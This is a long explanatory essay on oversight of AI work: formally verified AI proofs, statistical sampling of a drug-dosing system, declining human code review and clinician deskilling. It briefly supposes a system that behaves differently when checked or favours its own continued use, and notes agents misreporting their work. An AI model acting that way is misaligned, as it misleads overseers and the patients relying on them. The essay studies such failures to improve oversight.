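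The Navier–Stokes mismatches have little to do with this theorem. The paper's estimate is unambiguous, and anyone who compares it with the Lean theorem can see that one has four derivatives and the other has five. Bastounis and colleagues treat the design of trustworthy translators as an open problem and say they will publish work on it.

### Making the match inspectable

When a proof checker compares two expressions, it often has to replace a term with its definition. Proof assistants usually do this silently, with rules designed to make checking fast. *Unit* (Coquand, 2026) proposes a checker that uses one fixed rule and lists the definitions it substituted in each part of a proof. A person can then mark where a reader of the written proof would need a definition and compare those places with the list. If the checker substituted many definitions that a reader wouldn't need, the formal and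 written proofs may make different arguments.

In one part of a proof about cohomology, a branch of algebra and geometry, the checker expanded definitions 3,708 times because the formal proof described the same groups in two ways and kept converting between them. Rewriting the types to use one description cut the number to 447. The mathematical argument stayed the same, so an unexpected count like this is a reason to look more closely but doesn't by itself mean there is a mistake.

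Coquand has used Unit on more than 30,000 machine-written declarations, and each development they belong to takes under a minute to check. He acknowledges that matching reports can't rule out a different argument or a wrongly translated statement. The method also needs a written proof detailed enough to name the constructions and lemmas it uses, and most papers are not that detailed. No one seems to have tried it on anything as large as the Navier–Stokes proof.

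A quicker check would have caught both of the Navier–Stokes mismatches. Some Lean projects already have a *blueprint*, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every formalised statement and how the statements depend on one another. If OpenAI had linked each numbered statement in its paper to a Lean theorem, readers could have compared each pair. At five minutes a pair, a paper with 200 statements would take about 17 hours to check. If every pair matched, Lean would have verified every lemma in the paper, and any remaining mistakes would be in the written arguments between them.

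An AI system could look for mismatches first. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to describe each of the two that Bastounis and colleagues present, though someone had to choose the right lemma to ask about. Their questions also told the model that they suspected a mismatch, which could lead it to report one that isn't there. They therefore traced both mismatches through the paper and the code by hand, which they call delicate and highly time-consuming work.

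The Riemann proof has no paper to compare it with, but Rubinstein's guide could serve as one. If the guide follows the proof that Lean checked, each of its 13 unproved hypotheses should correspond to a theorem somewhere in the 17.4 million lines, perhaps in a different form. Finding that theorem would supply the missing proof of the hypothesis. If nobody can find one, the guide may explain a different argument.

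## Whether verified results can replace human understanding

Mathematicians can now be very confident that the Riemann Hypothesis is true without being able to explain why. Some people think this is enough, because a check that is sound establishes the result, and understanding is a separate good that can come later. Others think somebody has to understand what a system has done before anyone relies on it, because people need understanding to ask the right question, see where an answer applies and notice when a system is pursuing the wrong aim. This matters to the administrator too, because blood tests and records could settle many questions that she will never have time to study.

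### Chess engines and unread proofs

Chess players already rely on engines to find the best move, even when they can't follow the reasoning. Human judgement used to improve on what computers could do alone. In a 2005 tournament that Asimov Press describes, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. After AlphaZero appeared in 2017, a human partner no longer helped.

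Leo de Moura, who developed Lean, similarly said that if Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and the proof passed the kinds of checks that volunteers later ran on Alpöge's, he would consider it a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Interviewers had asked him and other researchers about this possibility before Alpöge's announcement, and a Japanese article, *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* ("The possibility of an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and the dilemma of human understanding"), summarises their answers.

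Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not count a 20-billion-token Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When an actual proof was released, the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Conrad was not a neutral observer, because he had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who was working on the rival proof.

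De Moura and Ellenberg could both accept that such a proof shows the hypothesis to be true, but they differ on what else a proof is for. Some mathematicians want both a true result and an understanding of it. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human author of one proof in OpenAI's October release would have earned an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In the earlier interviews, Kontorovich had said that he does mathematics because he wants to understand, and that he would ask an AI system how it had found its proof.

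### Using a theorem that nobody can explain

For some purposes it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia pointed out in the interviews that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x × ln x/(8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For x = 1,000,000, this allows an error of about 550. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the number of primes up to a million as 78,498 and the estimate as about 78,627, so the actual error is about 129. With Alpöge's proof, Schoenfeld's bound no longer depends on an unproved assumption, even for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them. Someone can use the bound without knowing how that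 proof works.

A reader still needs to know what the proof covers. It applies to the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but some papers assume a broader version, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says only that he expects to prove that version with more time. A reader who confused the two versions could treat a result as established when it still rests on an assumption.

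A sound check can also verify the wrong statement. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, use the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians take the natural numbers here to start at 1, but an AI system might include 0. Since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, the system could then give a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. Anyone who saw those three numbers would spot the problem in seconds, but not from the verdict alone.

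### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians still have most of their work to do after a proof assistant accepts a proof. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will soon handle a reasonable share of research, and asks what people want from solving problems. He considers solving as many as possible a poor goal because it rewards wrong proofs, so someone must also verify the proofs and then explain them clearly. Other mathematicians must also digest them by accepting the results and using them in their own work. Finally, the field has to absorb them into its definitive theory, often with a better proof than the original, in the form that students will learn.

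AI systems and Lean speed up generating and verifying proofs, and Tao allows that AI systems may become much better at explaining them. But authors can't digest a result for their colleagues, however good their tools are. If proofs arrive faster than people can digest them, they will pile up, a problem he calls proof indigestion. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has offered to check and vouch for.

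Tao thinks counting solved problems used to be a reasonable measure of progress because the other goals tended to follow. Solving a hard problem usually produced a new technique, which people learned and used elsewhere. He warns that the measure will stop working if people optimise for it, and the Navier–Stokes result is a good example. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on it for 88 hours. Mathematicians believe the answer, but in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, because it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. Knowing only that the equations can break down probably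 won't help an engineer with either.

A verified proof can lack what Klowden and Tao call its *penumbra*, the informal reasoning that explains why the proof works, whether it extends to other cases and how readers might reconstruct it. People usually supply some of this as they write. A system trained only for formal correctness could produce what the paper calls an "odorless" proof, which looks like a good one but offers little insight. The penumbra also makes an argument easier to repair. A misplaced sign can ruin a long calculation, but readers have a better chance of fixing the error if the proof has a clear strategy. Unlike a proof checked in Lean, the argument for a drug dose needs that protection.

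Tao adds that too much polish can remove helpful signs of difficulty. Readers can see where to slow down from a human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma. He proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and he considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if a machine has verified it. The rule seems sensible for journals, but if it applied to every form of publication, it would have kept the Riemann proof from people who only need to know that the hypothesis is true. Tao's appendix lists a registry of formal proofs, which could record such results while journals wait for an explanation.

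### Correctness and the value of a proof

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, defend a stronger view. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and they say it has epistemic value if it can play the roles that proofs play in mathematical practice. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for this value. A correct proof may establish something trivial, or show that a theorem is true without showing why. Some of Henri Poincaré's claims were wrong but still helped mathematicians towards the truth.

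The argument that correctness isn't enough is persuasive, and Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that many supporters of formal proof accept it. The argument from fruitful mistakes is less useful for judging AI systems. Poincaré's errors were valuable because other people found and learned from them. Weatherall and Wolfson also agree that a claim ultimately needs a correct argument to justify it.

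Weatherall and Wolfson also claim that even a sound AI-generated proof has no value except insofar as it leads people to engage with it as they would with a colleague's work. An anonymous reviewer objected that a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would surely be worth more than the same proof by a genius who never shared it. They agreed, and replied that the proof matters because it contributes to a shared human activity. But Alpöge's proof made Schoenfeld's bound unconditional, whether or not the proof inspires anyone. Weatherall and Wolfson could fairly answer that this value belongs to the theorem and not to the proof, but the theorem's value is what most people outside mathematics would be relying on.

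### Whether understanding can come later

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in the interviews that people may fail to understand a proof because it is poorly explained or because it is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Poor explanation seems to account for at least some of the recent trouble. After Maksym Radziwiłł cut OpenAI's 49-page proof of a result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to half a page, he called the company's papers on the result horribly written, according to Superinteressante. The proof also contained many ideas that specialists already knew. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had "toyed with" much of what it uses. That probably made the proof easier to shorten, and most mathematicians might still not understand a half-page version that satisfies Radziwiłł.

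The Riemann proof may also get shorter. Alpöge expected others to simplify it massively, and Datta reports that one team has reduced it to about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, a person could read that in about 211 hours instead of 48,000. However, the reported reduction comes from a single newspaper column that doesn't name the team, and shorter Lean code is often denser, so each line could take longer to read.

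People can explain an AI proof quickly when the right experts are available. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026) notes in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians published a paper the same day, verifying the argument and putting it into ordinary mathematical language. The mathematicians said that human experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve the argument.

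Superinteressante reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up after two hours on a paper written by Claude. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales first asks an AI system for the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI systems to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. If he is right, people may understand far more than they do now, but they will still have to check that the explanation matches the proof.

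### Where people can check outcomes

Chess and formal proof are unusually favourable cases for relying on results. People can fully specify what they want, soon find out whether they have it, and recover easily if they don't. The table compares them with two medical decisions.

| Decision | Can people state the goal completely? | When do they see the result? | Can they undo an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
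| A chess move | Yes, the rules define a win | Within hours | Yes, they can play again |
| A formal proof | Yes, if the formal statement is right | About a day for the Riemann proof | Usually, by withdrawing the claim |
| A phenytoin dose | Partly, as a target blood level | After a week or more | Partly, since a patient may already have had a fall |
| A hospital's standard diabetes drug | Hardly, because it must weigh side effects, cost and years of life | After years | Often not |

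Asimov Press adds that a chess engine can't change how the pieces move, but a powerful scientific system might change the concepts people use to describe the world. A goal stated before such a change could miss what matters.

The phenytoin dose shows how a result can pass every check and still be wrong for the patient. Suppose the system aims for a total blood level between 10 and 20 milligrams per litre, and the laboratory correctly reports 15. Normally about 90% of the drug binds to proteins in the blood and the other 10% is active, which here would be 1.5 milligrams per litre. But this patient's illness has lowered her protein levels, so 20% of the drug is active, or 3 milligrams per litre. A typical patient would have that much active drug at a total level of 30. Only someone who knows about protein binding would realise that the target was wrong for her.

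Medicine relies on results that nobody fully understands. Asimov Press notes that millions of people have taken metformin, a diabetes drug, over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't know exactly how it works. But the drug came out of a long series of experiments by people, including animal studies and clinical trials. Doctors also know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they know to be careful with patients whose kidneys are failing, even if a trial included no such patients.

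Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to how AI systems will do in other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability needed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to anything people can definitely test. If so, AI systems will improve fastest where outcomes are easiest to check, and a hospital will learn little from their success there about the quality of their advice on which diabetes drug to adopt.

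### What 3,000 clean results show

A hospital can't prove that a dosing system is right, but it can put an upper limit on the system's error rate by checking a sample of its recommendations. Suppose a pharmacist checks 3,000 recommendations and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and even lower when p is higher. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

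Statisticians call the general version the *rule of three*. After n clean results, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean results, the limit is about 1%. If the pharmacist finds one error in 3,000 recommendations, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the harm each error does. At 50 recommendations a day, a 0.1% error rate would mean up to 18 errors a year.

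The limit applies only to cases like the ones he checked. If 30 of the 3,000 patients had failing kidneys, 30 clean results show only that the error rate for such patients is below about 10%. If none of the patients were children, the hospital has learned nothing about children. The cases must also be independent. If the 3,000 recommendations cover only 100 patients, and the system tends to get either all or none of a patient's doses right, the hospital effectively has about 100 results and a limit of 3%.

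The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. The pharmacist can help ensure this by choosing cases at random after the system has answered, so it can't tell beforehand which ones he will check. But this won't reveal how it behaves when the stakes change. Suppose the hospital asks the system whether to switch to a competitor's. A system that favours its own continued use could give 3,000 correct doses and then bad advice on that question. The hospital would need evidence of how the system handles similar decisions, or an independent adviser.

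### Approval and comprehension

If the hospital has no useful record, it has to rely on somebody's judgement. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, distinguishes oversight that requires only approval from oversight that requires comprehension. Someone who understands nothing about the output can still approve it. For example, some coding agents ask users to approve a command that they have no realistic way of judging in the time available. When oversight requires comprehension, the reasons for a decision must be available in a form that someone can check. A one-word approval is fine if the person giving it has read those reasons.

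An overseer can sometimes check only part of an AI's work. Lumbroso had AI agents build a phone app, although he knew neither the programming language nor the app's internal design. He tested whether the app did what he wanted and read the agents' reasons for their choices. He could verify the reasons about the app's purpose. He could also question the reasons about the code, but only someone else could verify them. Similarly, the administrator could oversee the wording of a patient letter while a pharmacist checks the dose.

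Lumbroso proposes that the record of every consequential choice should state what condition would have reversed it. Someone who wasn't involved reads the record and predicts how a change in the situation would affect the choice. Then somebody gives the model the changed situation and compares the result with the prediction.

Suppose the system recommends a steady drip of piperacillin and explains that it would recommend one large daily dose for a drug whose effect depends on its peak level. The administrator reads in the hospital's guideline that gentamicin is such a drug, and asks the system about a patient who needs it. If the system still recommends a drip, she can tell, without knowing any other pharmacology, that it did not recommend the piperacillin drip for the reason it gave.

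The test doesn't show whether the reason is true. A system that wrongly assumes phenytoin levels rise in proportion to the dose will apply the assumption consistently, so it could pass every time. The evidence for the proposal is also thin. Lumbroso describes three projects of his own, which he calls illustrations, and didn't compare them with a different way of working.

He also discusses a risk assessment used in sentencing in Virginia, where judges could follow or ignore a recommendation for alternative punishment without recording a reason. Economists later found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. He says the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap. The case also partly supports checking outcomes, because each judge could have written a plausible reason for each sentence and the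 pattern would still have been visible only in the totals.

### Understanding the goal and the check

An overseer could also understand the goal and the check but not the solution. Mathematicians have done something like this since the 1970s, when a computer proof established that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Tao said in the interviews that there is still no conceptually clear proof. Klowden and Tao write that mathematicians became comfortable with such results as authors published code others could rerun, separated the computations into clearly stated lemmas, and added data readers could use as sanity checks.

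Park proposes a similar arrangement outside mathematics, in which AI systems doing consequential reasoning would have to state, in a form that a machine can check, the claims a decision depends on. For a drug, one such claim might be that the daily dose doesn't exceed the guideline's maximum for the patient's kidney function. He accepts that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or serve the wrong objective. The patient with low protein levels is an example, since a program could confirm that her phenytoin level was within the target range.

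This approach saves effort only if the goal and the check are easier to understand than the solution. That is true of the Riemann Hypothesis, whose statement is far shorter than a proof would be. It is partly true of a phenytoin dose, because a pharmacist could choose a target level for the active drug and order the right blood test without knowing how the system calculated the dose. For the diabetes drug, working out what the hospital wants may be harder than choosing a drug that provides it.

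People also need to know the subject to understand what a check covers. Park reports that one team formalised the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in Lean by assuming the two deepest results the disproof relies on. That is legitimate if the team discloses it, but a reader has to know some number theory to judge how much the team assumed.

### Trusting a system in stages

A hospital could also rely on a system more as its record grows. Suppose the system makes 50 recommendations a day. The pharmacist checks all of them for the first six days, until he has 300 clean results. He then checks one in five until he has 3,000, and one in twenty after that. He still checks every recommendation for drugs where an error could do irreversible harm. Mathematicians have reached a similar level of trust in Lean. Even before the volunteers reported their checks on the Riemann proof, James Maynard was 98 or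 99 percent certain it was right, according to Off the Kuff.

The risk is that the system changes after the hospital has started to trust it. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 2%, or about one error a day. If the pharmacist checks one recommendation in twenty, he will take about 20 days to find an error, and by then about 19 others will have reached patients. The hospital should therefore go back to checking everything after each update. Checking 300 recommendations in a row would give the pharmacist a 99.8% chance of finding at least one error. The hospital should also return to full checking when it starts using the system for a new group of patients, because the old record doesn't cover them.

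These checks need a pharmacist who can still recognise a wrong dose. Park argues that mathematical understanding is a practised form of judgement that takes years of training to build and that a country can't create on demand. The same is probably true of pharmacology. The pharmacist could keep in practice by working out some doses himself before seeing the system's answer, which would also give the hospital an independent check.

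## Human reviewers at work and in law

Software developers now decide every day to leave some code unread, because AI systems write it much faster than people can review it. A developer usually proposes a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at one software company while AI came to write most of its code.

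### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

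Total volume grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

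The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the extra code went through with a silent approval or no human review. By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. A silent approval leaves no evidence of whether the reviewer understood the code.

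Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI ones also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. So the decline probably came from the volume of code and the company's increasing use of automated review, rather than from greater trust in AI.

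The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI code was not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. They warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The study covered a single company, which had embraced AI and put no limit on spending for the tools.

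Open-source projects show a similar pattern, but only for some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories, mostly from AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

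Reviewers can read less without missing more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. To check for missed cancers, the researchers counted those that appeared between screening rounds and found no more with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). The software company has no comparable count of what its reviewers missed.

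### What reviewers choose to read

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Some read everything when the stakes were high. One said he approved every line because colleagues make decisions that depend on his knowing exactly how the code works. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

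Most of the developers relied on shortcuts. Many checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it, although agents don't always report their own work accurately. They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. In an unfamiliar field, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but said he was no judge of Go.

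All of these shortcuts can miss the same mistake. Suppose an agent writes a program that reads a patient's phenytoin level from the laboratory record and alerts staff if it is outside the target of 10 to 20 milligrams per litre. One external laboratory reports levels in micromoles per litre, so a normal level of 15 appears as about 60. The program compares 60 with 20 and issues an alert to withhold the drug, and withholding it could cause a seizure.

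The plan is to compare the level with the target range, which is right. The tests pass because they all use results from the hospital's own laboratory, and anyone skimming the code would see a sensible comparison with 10 and 20. A developer who doesn't know that laboratories use two units has no reason to object. One interviewee gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but a second agent working from this plan could easily make the same assumption about units. A pharmacist would probably spot the problem within a minute if the plan stated the assumed unit.

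Developers rarely read the agents' reasoning traces and mostly skimmed them when they did. One reason may be that they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. They also found that correcting an agent created more reading, because the agent might change code elsewhere and they had to review everything again. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size because he hadn't written the code.

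These accounts come from a small group of enthusiastic users, so they can't show how common each shortcut is. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found something similar in public projects. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code, who presumably know it less well, got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is a problem for oversight because their changes probably need more checking. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code, so reviewers who do engage with AI code may have to work harder.

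### Systems that people can diagnose on demand

Some teams have stopped expecting anyone to read every line. Stolze and Strässle interviewed five practitioners and surveyed 50 for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026). One interviewee said that reviewing AI-written code took three to four times as long as generating it. Another described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". A third had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature after AI-written changes had piled up for months without enough review.

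The teams responded by spreading supervision over several layers. They wrote more detailed specifications before the agent started, and turned recurring review comments into automatic checks that reject code with the same problems. People then concentrated on what these checks can't capture, such as whether the design makes sense. One interviewee proposed *operational explainability* as the standard for this human review. The system must stay diagnosable, so that people can reconstruct what it did from logs, diagrams and other tools when they need to. The idea rests largely on his account. He later became a co-author of the paper, but only after the researchers had finished coding the interviews.

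For the phenytoin program, this would mean recording each level it read, the unit it assumed and the rule that triggered the warning. If a nurse questioned a warning, a developer could find the mistake in minutes without having read the whole program. That standard is reasonable for failures that somebody notices and can reverse, but it helps much less if the nurse trusts a mistaken warning and withholds the drug. Another interviewee similarly said that a short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand its code, while moving a database requires precise understanding of every statement.

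Diagnosis on demand also requires someone on the team who still knows how to diagnose. A developer who has only approved code for two years may not know what to look for, even in perfect logs.

### Losing practice

The best-known measurement of this kind of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 19 doctors began using such a tool routinely but still did some procedures without it. Across 1,443 unassisted procedures, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. If the two groups of patients were comparable, about one in 17 in the later group had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

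The study was not randomised, though, and the patients or the doctors' workload could have changed at the same time as the tool arrived. Sánchez treats such before-and-after evidence as a signal that needs testing rather than a demonstrated effect.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they used an AI tool, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total.

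| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases for either the inexperienced or the experienced doctors. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss like the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The tool also made no clear difference to these doctors while they had it, so they may not have come to depend on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

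The two studies also measured different things. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, most of the extra adenomas that AI helped doctors find were 5 millimetres or smaller, and the Norwegian measure leaves out most of those. A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), points the other way from the Polish one. According to its title, trainees who started with AI support did better colonoscopies later.

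Together, these studies suggest that people can lose skill but don't inevitably do so. The studies concern spotting things in images, whereas an overseer of a dosing system has to judge an argument, and nobody has shown that the two skills fade at the same rate. A hospital could check whether its own pharmacists are losing skill by tracking, over a year, the doses they work out without the system.

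### What Article 14 requires

Dhanorkar and colleagues summarise the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring "the ability to understand system limitations and detect anomalies". According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), EU lawmakers in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

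A system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk. Article 14 would therefore probably not cover most of the code that He and colleagues studied, although it could cover a dosing system that counts as a medical device. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

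Someone who can't follow a system's reasoning could still meet part of the duty. The administrator could learn that the dosing system has a good record with adults, that nobody has tested it on children, and that it assumes normal protein levels. She can understand those limitations without knowing pharmacokinetics. She could also notice some anomalies, such as a dose twice as high as last month's.

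She couldn't catch the gentamicin error without a guideline or a pharmacist, so the hospital would need to assign part of the oversight of antibiotics to someone else. That seems a fair reading of the duty, though no court has ruled on it. A stricter reading might require each overseer to be able to judge the individual recommendation. The developer who shipped the Go feature would have more trouble under either reading, because he didn't know Go and couldn't say what would count as an anomaly.

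### What an explanation can contribute

*Keeping an Eye on AI* sets out five conditions for effective oversight. The first three concern noticing a problem, and the last two concern acting on it. Researchers from several fields developed the framework and tried out its template on four cases, including hiring and insulin delivery. They have not tested whether meeting the conditions reduces harm, but the list is useful for identifying where an explanation helps.

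| Condition | What a good explanation can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer has the relevant information | Assumptions, sources and uncertainty | Records of outcomes, and facts the system doesn't know |
| She notices the warning signs | A pointer to the weakest step | Time and attention |
| She interprets them correctly | Definitions, examples and the reason a sign matters | Experience, and feedback on her past decisions |
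| She is able to act | Some of the necessary knowledge | Authority, willingness and most of the skill |
| A suitable intervention is available | The options, and the likely effect of each | A pharmacist on duty, or time to wait for one |

Explanations help most with the first condition, for example by stating which unit the phenytoin program assumed. They help less with interpretation. The framework's researchers note that explainability doesn't guarantee understanding. General training about AI may not be enough either, and Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors who had received such training.

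Time is a separate problem, as the case of the software company shows. Each reviewer's load doubled while the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so reading everything would have meant reading roughly three and a half times as many lines. To keep total reading time the same, an explanation would have to cut the time per line by about 70%. A good summary might achieve that for routine changes, but the reviewer would then depend on the summary to know which changes were routine.

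Reviewers' authority and willingness depend on the organisation. The framework's researchers warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. The software company's target counted merged pull requests, so every rejection made the target harder to meet. The researchers also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so, and take the blame when something goes wrong.

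Suppose the administrator must approve 40 letters a day, and her manager receives a complaint whenever one goes out late. If she doubts a letter at four in the afternoon, she can learn from a clear explanation exactly what to ask the pharmacist. But she will call him only if he has time to answer and the hospital lets her hold the letter until the next morning.
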